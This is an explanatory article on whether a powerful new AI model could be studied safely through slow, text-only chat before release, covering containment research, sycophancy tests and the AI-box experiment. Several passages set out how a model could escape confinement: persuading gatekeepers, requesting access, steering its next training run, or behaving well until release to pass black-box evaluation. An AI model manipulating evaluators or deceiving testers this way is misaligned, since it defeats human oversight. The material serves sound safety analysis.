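# Could a GPT-5-class AI model be studied safely through slow, text-only chat before its release?

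## What is being proposed

AI developers test their most capable models before releasing them, but a powerful enough model could do harm during the tests. One suggested precaution is to let the model communicate only through written messages, at the pace of a human correspondent, and to question it hard before the public can use it. The idea is that a model restricted in this way could do little damage, yet its answers would still teach its developers a good deal.

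In a session under these rules, an evaluator (a person who tests the model and reports on it) might type a question such as which of two proofs contains an error, and where. The model replies at about 35 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed, so an answer of about fifty words takes nearly a minute and a half. The model cannot look anything up, run a program, open a file or write to anyone else. The evaluator reads the answer, thinks, perhaps asks a colleague, and types the next question. If the evaluator's turns take as long as the model's, the model writes about a thousand words in an hour, or two printed pages.

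### Chat, tools and agents

The model under study is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. Training on enormous quantities of text adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and further training gets the model to answer questions and follow instructions. An explainer from the University of Edinburgh traces these models to 2017, when Google researchers found a design that could capture very complex patterns in long sequences of words. Researchers can still only partly explain how the numbers produce a particular answer, so developers learn what a new model can do largely by trying it out.

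Most people first used such a model through a chat window. In *Playing With Fire*, written in April 2023, the entrepreneur Steve Blank remarked that ChatGPT, the chat program of the American company OpenAI, had until then stayed inside a chat box. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published on 23 March, had already announced tools that let the program fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services. Even without plugins, anyone who could call the model from their own code could connect it to almost anything with slightly more effort, as the blog post *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* pointed out.

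An agent goes further than a chat program with a few tools. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5* describes the full goal as a system that operates independently in the real world and flexibly pursues long-term goals. The game designer Toran Bruce Richards made an early attempt, AutoGPT, in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On AutoGPT*, GPT-4 had no goals in its basic form. Richards's program added the missing parts by having GPT-4 list tasks, put them in order and carry them out, giving it web browsing through plug-ins, and storing the results in an outside memory so that the next round could build on them. AutoGPT accomplished very little at first because it kept drifting off task or getting caught in loops, but it showed that the same model can be a chat program or an agent, depending on what people connect to it. "Text only" is therefore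 a limit on those connections that a developer can relax in an afternoon.

### The four conditions

The proposal concerns a very capable model whose limits nobody yet knows. This rules out studying last year's model, or a smaller version of the new one, and assuming that the results carry over. The unknown limits also justify the proposal's other conditions, since nobody needs to quarantine a system that millions of people already use without incident.

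Under the text-only condition, the model receives and sends only text, with no images or voice, and people read all of it. It has no tools, code execution or internet access. No other program may act on its output before a person has read it. Evaluators also may not run a program they copy out of the chat, because doing so would give the model code execution.

Human speed means capping the length and pace of the model's messages at what a person could type. The model could not, for example, send four hundred pages in ten seconds. The cap does not limit how much the model computes between messages, so even a fifty-word reply may require a great deal of computation. A 2024 forum post, *Slowed ASI*, instead suggests running a superhuman AI on inherently slow hardware, such as DNA or chemical computers, so that it thinks more slowly than a person. The post contrasts this with ordinary confinement,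 which leaves a superintelligence as clever as it was. The human-speed cap resembles ordinary confinement in that respect, because it slows the conversation but not the model's thinking.

A cap on typing speed gives the evaluator time to understand what the model writes, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes a stricter rule for AI systems that act in the world. Before any consequential step, the system must get approval from a person who really understands the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, even if the system first has to teach that person the background and quiz them.

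The last condition, that the study come before release, applies to a finished or nearly finished model. It excludes learning from public use, which has been a large part of how OpenAI works. When the company announced plugins, it said it was launching them gradually to study real-world use and safety problems as they arose. The condition also excludes anything that might go wrong during training.

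Some form of pre-release study is already normal practice. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on what developers should do if such tests find something dangerous, says that OpenAI gave ARC Evals, a team of outside evaluators, access to GPT-4 before its release. METR, the organisation that grew out of that team, had GPT-5 for four weeks before its release. Developers also usually publish a system card, a report on how they tested a model and what they found. The proposal differs from current practice by restricting evaluators to slow, text-only chat. It leaves open how many evaluators there should be, how long they should take, and whether any of them should also be a gatekeeper, a person with the power to give the model more access.

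### Where the idea comes from

No one is known to have proposed the four conditions as a set. They are reconstructed from suggestions that circulated separately, so no one person should be held responsible for the whole set.

The nearest precedent is a 2022 forum post, *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The post belongs to an older literature on containment, or "boxing", which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators chose. It recommends training the system in a box, testing it through narrow channels before deployment, and opening wider channels only as confidence grows. It adds that the same amount of information is less risky if people have time to check it properly, which is close to the reasoning behind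 chatting at human speed. But it prefers an automated test that returns a single percentage to conversation. People would read the system's prose only late in the process, if at all, because prose gives the system a chance to manipulate them.

The forum post *AI box question* asked about an even narrower channel. It started from the belief that a superintelligence could do anything to a person through a text terminal, and asked whether restricting it to a short list of replies, such as "yes", "no" and "maybe", would solve the problem. One answer doubted that boxing was still seriously debated, since people were eager to give the models of the time full access to the web.

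The demand for testing before taking the next step came from a different source, the debate over whether to slow AI down. In *Is it time for a pause?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2023) described her ideal as a cycle of stopping, running many safety evaluations, building slightly bigger models, then stopping to test again. She did not ask for the evaluations to be done by chat.

### Three separate questions

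Arguments about such a study often conflate three questions: whether the study is safe while it runs, whether researchers would learn anything from it, and whether a good result would justify releasing the model. Someone can consistently think the study is safe but useless, or that it is safe and useful but not enough to justify release.

Safety during the study and safety after release need separate answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 survey of the arguments about pausing AI, mentions two reasons why a regulator who tests new models might fail to protect anyone. A model might deliberately trick the regulator into thinking it safe, or it might be so powerful that it endangers humanity from inside a walled-off test environment, before anyone has approved it. The deceptive model could be harmless throughout the study and do its damage after release, whereas studying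 the very powerful model would itself be dangerous.

The same survey reports the view that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, works better when researchers have more advanced models to experiment on. That is a reason to study the strong model rather than a weak one, but it does not favour chat over other methods. Even if a month of chat were safe, evaluators might learn little about what the model would do with a computer and a day to use it.

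Deciding whether to release the model then means inferring, from a few evaluators' short exchanges with it, how it will behave in a product with millions of users and whatever tools its developer adds. Those tools can come soon after release. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022 as a chat window, and OpenAI announced tools for it less than four months later. A finding that the model behaved well in chat would have described the product accurately only for those few months.

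A chat study can provide stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A single transcript of a model trying to manipulate an evaluator is reason enough to withhold the model from release. A month of clean transcripts proves much less, because a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would also produce them if it was careful enough to wait before acting on those aims.

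### Two meanings of "GPT-5-class"

In the debates of 2023 and 2024, "GPT-5" mostly meant the next large step beyond GPT-4, a model that did not yet exist and whose power was unknown. Since August 2025, a "GPT-5-class" model can also mean one about as capable as the product OpenAI released under that name. An argument that is sound for one meaning may be wrong for the other.

The older meaning took hold in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to develop shared safety rules under outside audit. The letter did not mention GPT-5. The name came from a Digital Trends headline, *Tech leaders call for pause of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 development*, when just over a thousand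 people had signed. By September, the number had reached 30,000, according to *Debate series* (West, 2023). One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, told a US Senate subcommittee that summer that his research over the past decade had been about how people keep power over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are (*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

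The letter would have delayed the training of the next model, while the chat proposal would allow the training and delay the release. The proposal can therefore help only if the trained model is still controllable when the study begins.

In May 2024, a campaigner recruiting for protests against AI wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GPT-5's training was probably starting around then. The campaigner thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but was not sure, because developers could forecast a model's average prediction error fairly well but almost nothing else about it. The campaigner said evaluations might catch a catastrophic risk before wide deployment, but GPT-5 might also be devious enough to get past all black-box testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, or it might be too late as soon as training finished. Both worries apply to the chat proposal, which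 is a very pure form of black-box testing and starts only once training is over or nearly over. One commenter replied to the post that the chance of extinction from GPT-5 was about one in 10,000.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after 5,000 hours of adversarial testing by the company and outside partners. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) described a quick model for most questions, a slower "thinking" model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. METR, which measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, found that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. In the system card, OpenAI presented the two main models as successors to GPT-4o and o3, which its customers already had.

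GPT-5 was strong, but a smaller jump than its name had led people to expect. According to Peter Wildeford's *GPT-5*, its gain on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, followed the existing trend. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged that GPT-5 was not a step change over competing systems or OpenAI's own recent models, though it did look like one compared with the GPT-4 of 2023. Because OpenAI had spread that larger step over several releases, a quarantine before any single release could not have caught all of it.

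In November 2025, OpenAI was already replacing GPT-5 Pro, the most powerful version of GPT-5, three months after releasing it (Willison 2025). As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading developers have stronger unreleased models.

If "GPT-5-class" means a model at the level of the GPT-5 released in 2025, the question is mostly historical, because hundreds of millions of people have used that system, often with tools attached. The term's older meaning was a model more capable than existing ones by a large but unknown amount. In that sense, the question comes up again whenever a developer finishes training a model stronger than any it has tested before.

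## The case for studying a strong model through slow text chat

A developer that has just trained such a model has to start testing it somewhere. The case for starting with slow text chat rests on five premises:

1. A model that can only send text to a person cannot act on the world except through that person.
2. At human speed, people can read, log and discuss every word before anyone acts on it.
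3. The evaluators can stop the session at any point.
4. Conversation reveals what the model knows, whether it is honest, whether it manipulates people and what it says its aims are.
5. The developer can use what it learns to change the model, or decide not to release it.

A trained model has effects only when someone runs it and connects its output to something. In this study, the output goes to a screen that an evaluator reads. To copy itself to another computer, the model would have to get a person to do the copying. A person can refuse, ask why, or fetch a colleague, whereas a web server usually carries out a well-formed request.

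Slow chat produces so little text that the evaluators can read all of it. At two printed pages an hour, a full working day produces about sixteen pages, which three people could read the same evening. The developer could also hold back each reply until a second person has read it. The readers don't need to be cleverer than the model to notice when it asks an odd question, such as who looks after the building's network. If someone later discovers a new form of manipulation, the evaluators can search the old transcripts for it.

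A chat model is easy to stop because it runs only to answer messages, whereas an agent that has rented a server may keep running after its owner closes the window. But evaluators will still remember what they read after a session ends, so stopping helps only if someone notices a problem before the text has influenced them.

Evaluators can use conversation to test a model's knowledge, honesty and tendency to manipulate. To test its knowledge, they can ask it to explain a dangerous laboratory procedure, for example, and have a specialist check the answer. To test its honesty, they can ask questions they already know the answers to. To look for manipulation, an evaluator can mention having the power to grant internet access and see whether the model tries to manipulate them. The model's account of its own aims is the weakest evidence, since a reassuring answer is easy to write. In *What Are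 Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), an essay against pausing AI, the economist Robin Hanson granted that AI systems might deceive people when they could get away with it. He replied that people do too, which is why we test them in unusual situations, "especially for deception".

Evaluators' findings are useful only if the developer can still act on them. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reports that its red teaming of GPT-5 (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a benchmark of models' attempts to persuade people led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. Developers also repair released models, but before release no customer depends on the faulty version, and the developer can still decide not to release the model.

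### Taking away one condition at a time

If the developer gives the same model a web browser, the model can send information out as well as receive it. Every page request reaches somebody else's computer, and a web form can place an order, post a message or open an account. The evaluators still get a log, but they read it after the model has acted. Web pages also bring in text from strangers, who may have planted instructions for the model to follow. The developer could restore the human check by requiring a person to approve every click, but this would make the browser so slow that evaluators might as well look up the pages themselves and paste in the text.

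If the developer runs a thousand text-only chats at once, each at human speed, together they produce about a million words an hour. A person reading 250 words a minute reads 15,000 an hour, so keeping up would take 67 people reading without a break. Researchers who work at this scale use software to read the replies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested whether models that play agreeable characters also agree more with users, and collected about 1.36 million replies from each of 13 models. Grading one model's replies by hand, at a minute each, would take more than eleven working years. The researchers ruled out human grading as too expensive and used a program to sort the replies by keywords and patterns.

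Having a program sort the replies unread was reasonable for a study of models already in use, where little depends on any single reply. An unread reply also can't persuade anyone. But the program acts on text that no person has seen, which the text-only condition forbids. It could also file a reply under "agree" when the model had tried something alarming in it. Still, a thousand sessions are far more likely to bring out rare behaviour.

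Opening the chat to the public removes different protections. The evaluators are a small group who know the model might be dangerous and can discuss what they see, while members of the public use it alone, often for advice they can't check. Some will paste its code straight into a working system. The developer can still switch the model off, but doing so will anger customers and won't recall the text that millions of people have already read or used.

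Public users bring problems that no evaluator would think of, but developers can recover part of that variety without releasing the new model. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a trial check, run before release, that estimated how often the model would behave in ways that matter for safety. The company used conversations that people had already had with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, after removing identifying details. Evaluators in a slow chat could use a few hundred such conversations, although these would show only what people had asked of the older model.

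### Containment as a research instrument

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) presents a more technical version of this argument. In its scenario, a team has built a system without understanding its abilities or motives, and has to test the system to learn what they are.

Their example is a system trained to get the highest possible score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game so thoroughly that it finds bugs, as human players have done, and one of them lets it run its own code. It sets its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the game's four-byte score field. It may then discover that the program outside the game stores the score in a larger field, and that breaking into that program would allow an even higher score. By this point the system, whose only goal is still a high score, is running its own code on a server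 and may learn that there is an internet with other games of Mario on it.

The example shows why the researchers thought the test needed to establish whether a system is safe could itself be dangerous. A container is meant to let researchers run that test safely and trust the result. The table gives the paper's six requirements for a container and what each would mean in a slow text chat.

| Requirement | What it means | In a slow text chat |
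|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | The system cannot reach the internet, signal by radio interference, read deleted files or leave itself notes between tests | The developer isolates the computers that run the model, so that the chat is the only way out |
| Trustworthy records | The system cannot alter the logs of its own operation | A separate machine keeps the transcript |
| Reliable checks | Tripwires shut the system down when it misbehaves, and it can neither remove them nor study them closely | Evaluators can end the chat, and software watches the computers underneath |
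| Reproducibility | The same input gives the same result, so researchers can study odd behaviour again | The developer fixes the random numbers that help choose each word, then replays the question |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after each test | Every chat starts with no memory of earlier ones |
| Isolation between tests | Experiments that run at the same time cannot exchange messages | Evaluators do not carry text from one chat into another |

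A chat window alone provides almost none of this, because it limits what the evaluators see, while most of the requirements concern the computers behind it. Babcock and colleagues warned that disconnecting those computers from the internet isn't enough either, because that doesn't protect the test data or the hardware. They knew of no software that met all six requirements, and recommended several overlapping barriers so that a fault in one would not compromise the whole container.

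In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) agreed with critics of containment that it is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They saw it as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons, such as having learned what people value or helping their developers find and correct their faults. A system with both properties would not need a container, but developers are very unlikely to get those properties right at the first attempt, so they need to contain the failed attempts while studying them.

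The researchers sorted containment measures by how much of a burden they impose. Light measures, such as a firewall, take little more than installing a piece of software. Medium measures noticeably slow the work, for example by having independent supervisors watch the system as it runs. Heavy measures are meant to contain even a superintelligence, and one of them restricts the system to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. In 2016 they observed that limiting a system to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would also make it much harder to study.

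Slow chat fits awkwardly into this scheme. It takes away the model's tools and most of its speed, so it reduces the model's usefulness nearly as much as a heavy measure would. But it lets the model write free prose, so it can't offer the theoretical guarantee that heavy containment requires. Defenders of slow chat can answer that the loss of usefulness lasts only as long as the study, and that the model is worth questioning because it can write prose.

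Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical security flaw within the previous two years. They also worried that researchers would put up with an inconvenient container for a while, then disable a vital part of it to get around a limitation. A developer can carefully choose and train the very few people who need to talk to the system, but the system might deceive them in extremely clever ways. An employee might also release the system on purpose, out of conviction.

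One of their precautions is no longer available. They proposed keeping sensitive material, including books on psychology, salesmanship and computer security, away from the system, and thought this feasible because researchers control everything a contained system learns from. But a large language model's training data usually includes a great deal on all three subjects. Containment can still keep the model from learning who its evaluators are, though its training has already covered a lot about people in general.

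### An example: does the model flatter?

An evaluator shows the model a mathematical proof with a gap on its second page, mentions having written it, and gets warm praise. The model may have missed the gap, seen it and said nothing in order to please, or had another reason to let the proof pass. The evaluator can't tell which from a single reply, but slow chat gives them time to find out.

They first open a new chat, present the proof as a stranger's work and ask whether the second page is complete, repeating this until they have done it five times. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also uses five repeats to establish a model's "default belief", meaning the answer it consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The study counts a later answer that contradicts this belief as a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also requires the belief to be consistent with the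 model's answers to related questions, so the evaluator might ask about a later step that depends on the missing one. If the model overlooks the gap every time, the simplest explanation for the praise is that the model didn't know the step was missing.

If the model finds the gap when asked neutrally, the evaluator brings the personal pressure back. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, did this with multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question plainly, then again with a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They kept only the questions that a model got right the first time and wrong the second, so they could attribute the error to the remark rather than to a lack of knowledge. In another version, they expressed no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one,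 so a model that followed the content would be right to change its letter.

Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for stating an opinion, though many testers do it. Chen and colleagues looked inside three small models and found that the question worked through different components than a stated opinion did. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that the question can't separate sycophancy from ordinary instability, since a model that wavers under any challenge will also change its answer.

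The evaluator can also tell the model in one chat that the proof is surely sound and in another that the same proof surely has a hole. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures flattery by how far a model's agreement shifts between opposite framings like these. If the model's verdict follows the user's opinion both times, the model is responding to the user more than to the proof.

Wording affects a model's answers more than an evaluator might expect. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put twenty everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models and accepted only yes or no as an answer. Asked "Is Luna the better choice?", the models said yes 48% of the time on average. They agreed 41% of the time with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% of the time when the sentence ended in "maybe?". Someone who had tried only "right?" might have concluded that many of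 the newer models resist flattery. But when users wrote that they had settled on Luna and then asked if it was the better choice, agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the plain question, with increases in all but one model. The choice of baseline question also affects the measured result. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" as the baseline, the models said yes 71% of the time, and adding "right?" to the matching statement then seemed to lower agreement by 17 points instead of 7.

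Bhalla and Gligorić, by contrast, found that flattery increased as users sounded more committed. Both findings can be true because the two studies phrased the pressure differently. An evaluator who tries several phrasings is less likely to mistake the result of one for a general rule, and slow chat leaves time to do this. Parikh's test needs 480 one-word answers for each phrasing, and an evaluator who typed every question at 35 words a minute would finish in under five hours. Software can run the same test for about a dollar per model, so typing by hand makes sense only for a model that nobody yet trusts enough to test with software.

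To learn something definite, the evaluator should decide in advance which results would count as evidence. Suppose they choose ten flawed proofs and ten sound ones. The model finds nine of the ten flaws when the user says a stranger wrote the proofs, but only three when the user claims to have written them. A colleague repeats the test in fresh chats with different wording, and the model finds nine and four. The sound proofs are needed because a model that objected to every stranger's proof would also score well on the flawed ones. If the model accepts the sound proofs in both conditions, the developer has learned that it can see the flaws but often doesn't mention them to users who say the work is their own. If it had found nine flaws in both conditions, the evaluators would have evidence that it doesn't flatter people about their proofs, but this would tell them little about how it treats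 someone asking for medical advice.

A model that finds flaws everywhere except in the code its developers use to monitor it would be worse than a flattering one. That pattern would suggest the model was misleading them for a reason of its own, and would justify stopping the study. But the method could miss this, because it compares the model's answers under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to lie. A model that always lied about the monitoring code would give the same answer both times.

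Flattery is easier to act on. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models not to flatter helped only moderately and sometimes backfired, but flattery fell close to zero in all six models tested when they were asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. A developer who tries either instruction has to rerun the test, preferably with new phrases, because a model that no longer flatters in response to "right?" may still do so in response to "maybe?".

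### How capable a model could be

The five premises at most support using slow text chat only with a model that might be dangerous with tools but can't yet outwit a few trained people who expect trickery and together read everything it writes. Babcock and other containment researchers wrote in 2016 that past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that past a still higher level, even its log files need careful handling.

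The GPT-5 of 2025 falls well below that limit. Its wide public use since then suggests that a month of slow chat with professional evaluators before release would have added almost no risk. It is harder to judge which side of the limit a model of unknown power falls on, and the developer has to do so before the first session. Increasing capability in small steps, as in Piper's cycle of testing and building, makes that judgement less of a guess. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals' work on GPT-4, likewise advised in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* against multiplying the training computation by a hundred in one go. If evaluators could handle the previous model easily, they have some reason to expect that they can handle a slightly stronger one, unless abilities jump suddenly.

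The safety of the study therefore depends on how well trained staff can resist a very persuasive model, and on how much the model can hide from them in a few pages of innocent-looking text. Reading every word doesn't protect anyone if the readers can't judge what they read. The study's usefulness depends on how well behaviour in a chat predicts behaviour elsewhere. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this difficulty to that of King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give his daughters having seen only how they behaved while he still had it. Even a good prediction would help only if it came early enough for the developer to act on it and the developer were willing to hold back a finished product.

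## The case that a text channel would not make a dangerous model safe to study

The main objection to this plan appeared in 2002, in a short imagined dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. One speaker suggests sealing an AI in hardware that can affect the world only through a single channel to its programmers until they believe it is safe. The other answers that this might work for "dumber-than-human AI", but that a mind that thinks faster and better than a person could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. This speaker adds that more security on the box would make no difference, because "Humans are not secure."

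Yudkowsky and the defenders of slow chat agree that a model that can only send text has to act through a person. The defenders see that person as a barrier, since people can refuse or ask why, but Yudkowsky thinks a capable enough mind can manipulate the person like any other part of the system. A model that influences what evaluators believe can get their passwords, exploit their colleagues' trust in them and shape the opinions that the developer will act on.

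### Ways out through a reader

The most direct way for a model to get out of a text channel is to ask its gatekeeper. It could say, for example, that it has half of a vaccine design and needs two days with a database to finish it. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a system more intelligent than people could presumably find many things to say that would get it access, such as describing the diseases it could cure or the lives it could save in the coming months.

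A model might also get out without anyone deciding to release it. Yudkowsky mentions a keeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, and another who allows "input-only" internet access that still lets the AI send page requests. The rules of slow chat forbid web access and running code from the chat, but they don't forbid taking advice. The model could therefore influence how the developer trains its next version by suggesting a change that an engineer finds sensible and adopts.

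A misaligned model in a pre-release study may not need either method, because the developer already hopes to release it. If the model behaves well until its release, evaluators will have no suspicious requests to refuse.

Chalmers imagined developers creating AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and watching it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a system is useful only if it affects us somehow. At a minimum we have to observe it, and observing it lets information pass from its world into ours. A system far more intelligent than people could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released.

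Chalmers argued that a leakproof arrangement would also require keeping information from leaking in. The keepers should not talk to the system directly or give it information about people, including human texts. Chatting with a large language model breaks both rules, since developers train these models on human texts. Chalmers still thought imperfect confinement was worthwhile for early systems, because it would probably give people time to observe them without handing over control. He suggested allowing limited communication only after that period, if the systems seemed to have the right properties. The slow-chat proposal skips this initial observation period and starts with communication.

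In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a case closer to slow chat, an AI system called an oracle that can only answer questions. They reviewed ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Other researchers have since designed more restricted oracles to address this kind of objection.

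### The AI-box experiment

The first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue insists that no words could persuade someone to release an AI if they had firmly resolved not to. Yudkowsky offered to test this on people who believed it. He would play the AI and the other person the gatekeeper in a private text chat of at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay them $10.

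The first two games had no agreed rules beyond the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set, which he said he had already followed when playing the AI. The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking them into typing the words by accident doesn't count. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, the phrase that ends the game is "you are out".

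The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the full time but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. The AI player decides the results of any tests within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both players then treat it as real.

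Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list in July 2002 that people who read a transcript would say the argument wouldn't have convinced them, and would go on believing that no argument could. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer).

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002, the second with $20 at stake. In his 2008 essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could talk his way out. He won the first of these and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had therefore won three of his five games as the AI. He revealed only that his method involved no clever trick and that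 he "just did it the hard way."

A player called Tuxedage also played the AI box game, losing as the AI in January 2013 and later winning, as described in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The second win in the title came from playing the gatekeeper. Tuxedage had lost two more games by the end of September. In the comments on the post, Tuxedage reported knowing of only one other person besides Yudkowsky who had won as the AI, although many had tried, and advised gatekeepers that they should win by default.

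Tuxedage won as the AI with a prepared script that relied heavily on emotion. One tactic depended on making the gatekeeper lose their sense of reality, and Tuxedage felt uncomfortable even thinking about using it. The gatekeeper, SoundLogic, had agreed to play out of curiosity because they couldn't imagine what kind of argument might work. When asked afterwards whether they stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic thought it over and said no. They described going through something like a phase of wanting to let it out that lasted quite a while.

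### What the games are worth as evidence

Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, a single honest loss by someone who couldn't imagine being persuaded is enough to show that failing to imagine it is a poor guide to whether it can happen. The results are a poor basis for estimating how often a gatekeeper would give in. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won four of their nine games as the AI, but they were unusually determined players, and nobody has a full count of the games other people played and lost.

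Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell why the gatekeepers gave in. Some readers have wondered whether the gatekeepers agreed to say they had lost so that the public would take AI risk more seriously. Yudkowsky denied bribing anyone or breaking the spirit of the game. The evidence for Tuxedage's win is slightly better, because another person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

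The gatekeepers were also volunteers from a small community that enjoys long arguments about AI, and some of them were curious about how losing would feel. A developer could choose people who are less curious and more stubborn. Money may matter too, since Yudkowsky won both games with $20 or less at stake but only one of the three with much larger sums. But he thought the gatekeepers in those three games were just curious, not sincerely convinced that they couldn't be persuaded, so the money was not the only difference.

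The rules favour the AI side in ways that a developer could avoid. A slow-chat study can have several readers, let any of them stop the session, give none of them the power to grant access, and impose a delay. If SoundLogic had needed to wait a week and get a colleague's agreement, the change of mind might have come before the decision took effect. A real model that promised a cure for cancer would also have to produce one that specialists could check.

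In other ways, the gatekeeper's task in the game is easier than an evaluator's would be. Evaluators would have to hold out for weeks as part of their job, against a system that might be much more persuasive than any human player. The model could also win by tricks that the game doesn't count. The game already uses the proposed channel, since both players send only text at typing speed. If they take equal turns at 35 words a minute, the AI side writes about 2,100 words in two hours, or a little over four printed pages. That has apparently been enough for a person to win, so a slow text channel gives little protection to someone facing a skilled persuader alone.

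### Thinking time behind a slow reply

Tuxedage warned anyone playing the AI to plan their arguments in advance, because they would have no time to think during the game. A model in a slow chat would have plenty of time to think, because the speed cap limits only how fast it outputs text.

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of a word. At 35 words a minute, a visible reply of about 54 words, or 70 tokens, takes 92 seconds. A model that produced 100 tokens a second could generate 9,200 tokens of working in that time, about 130 for every token in the reply. It could write fifty drafts and use the remaining 5,700 tokens to predict how this particular evaluator would react to each. At 20 tokens a second, the ratio would fall to about 26 to 1, which is still a lot of preparation for one paragraph.

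The evaluators could ask to see the model's working, but 9,200 tokens is about 7,000 words, which would take a person 28 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At twenty replies an hour, each hour of chat would produce more than nine hours of reading, so a few people could no longer read everything.

The developer could instead limit the model's hidden reasoning, perhaps to 500 tokens a reply. This would reduce the model's advantage, but if the released product has no such limit, evaluators would be studying a weaker system than the one customers will use. Slow chat also gives evaluators more time to think, since they can take a day over a reply while the model sits idle. Whether this makes up for the model's advantage depends on how good its thinking is, which can't be determined from the number of tokens.

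### A proof that no checker works for every program

If people are the weak point, a developer might want a program that checks in advance whether the model will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, proved that no such program can work in every case. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for all programs and inputs.

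The new proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and build a larger program that first runs T on I in isolation. If T stops, the larger program goes on to do something harmful.
3. The larger program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
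4. Give the larger program to the harm checker. Its answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So no perfect harm checker exists.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it found one. The checker would then have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the larger program was dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues defined containment as stopping a program whenever it would do harm and allowing it to run otherwise, so they concluded that containment is impossible to compute. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

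The paper got a lot of press attention after Alfonseca and colleagues published it in a journal in January 2021. The next month, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. Roman Yampolskiy, who helped draw up the container requirements of 2016, has also pointed out that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs, although he argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can never fully control advanced AI.

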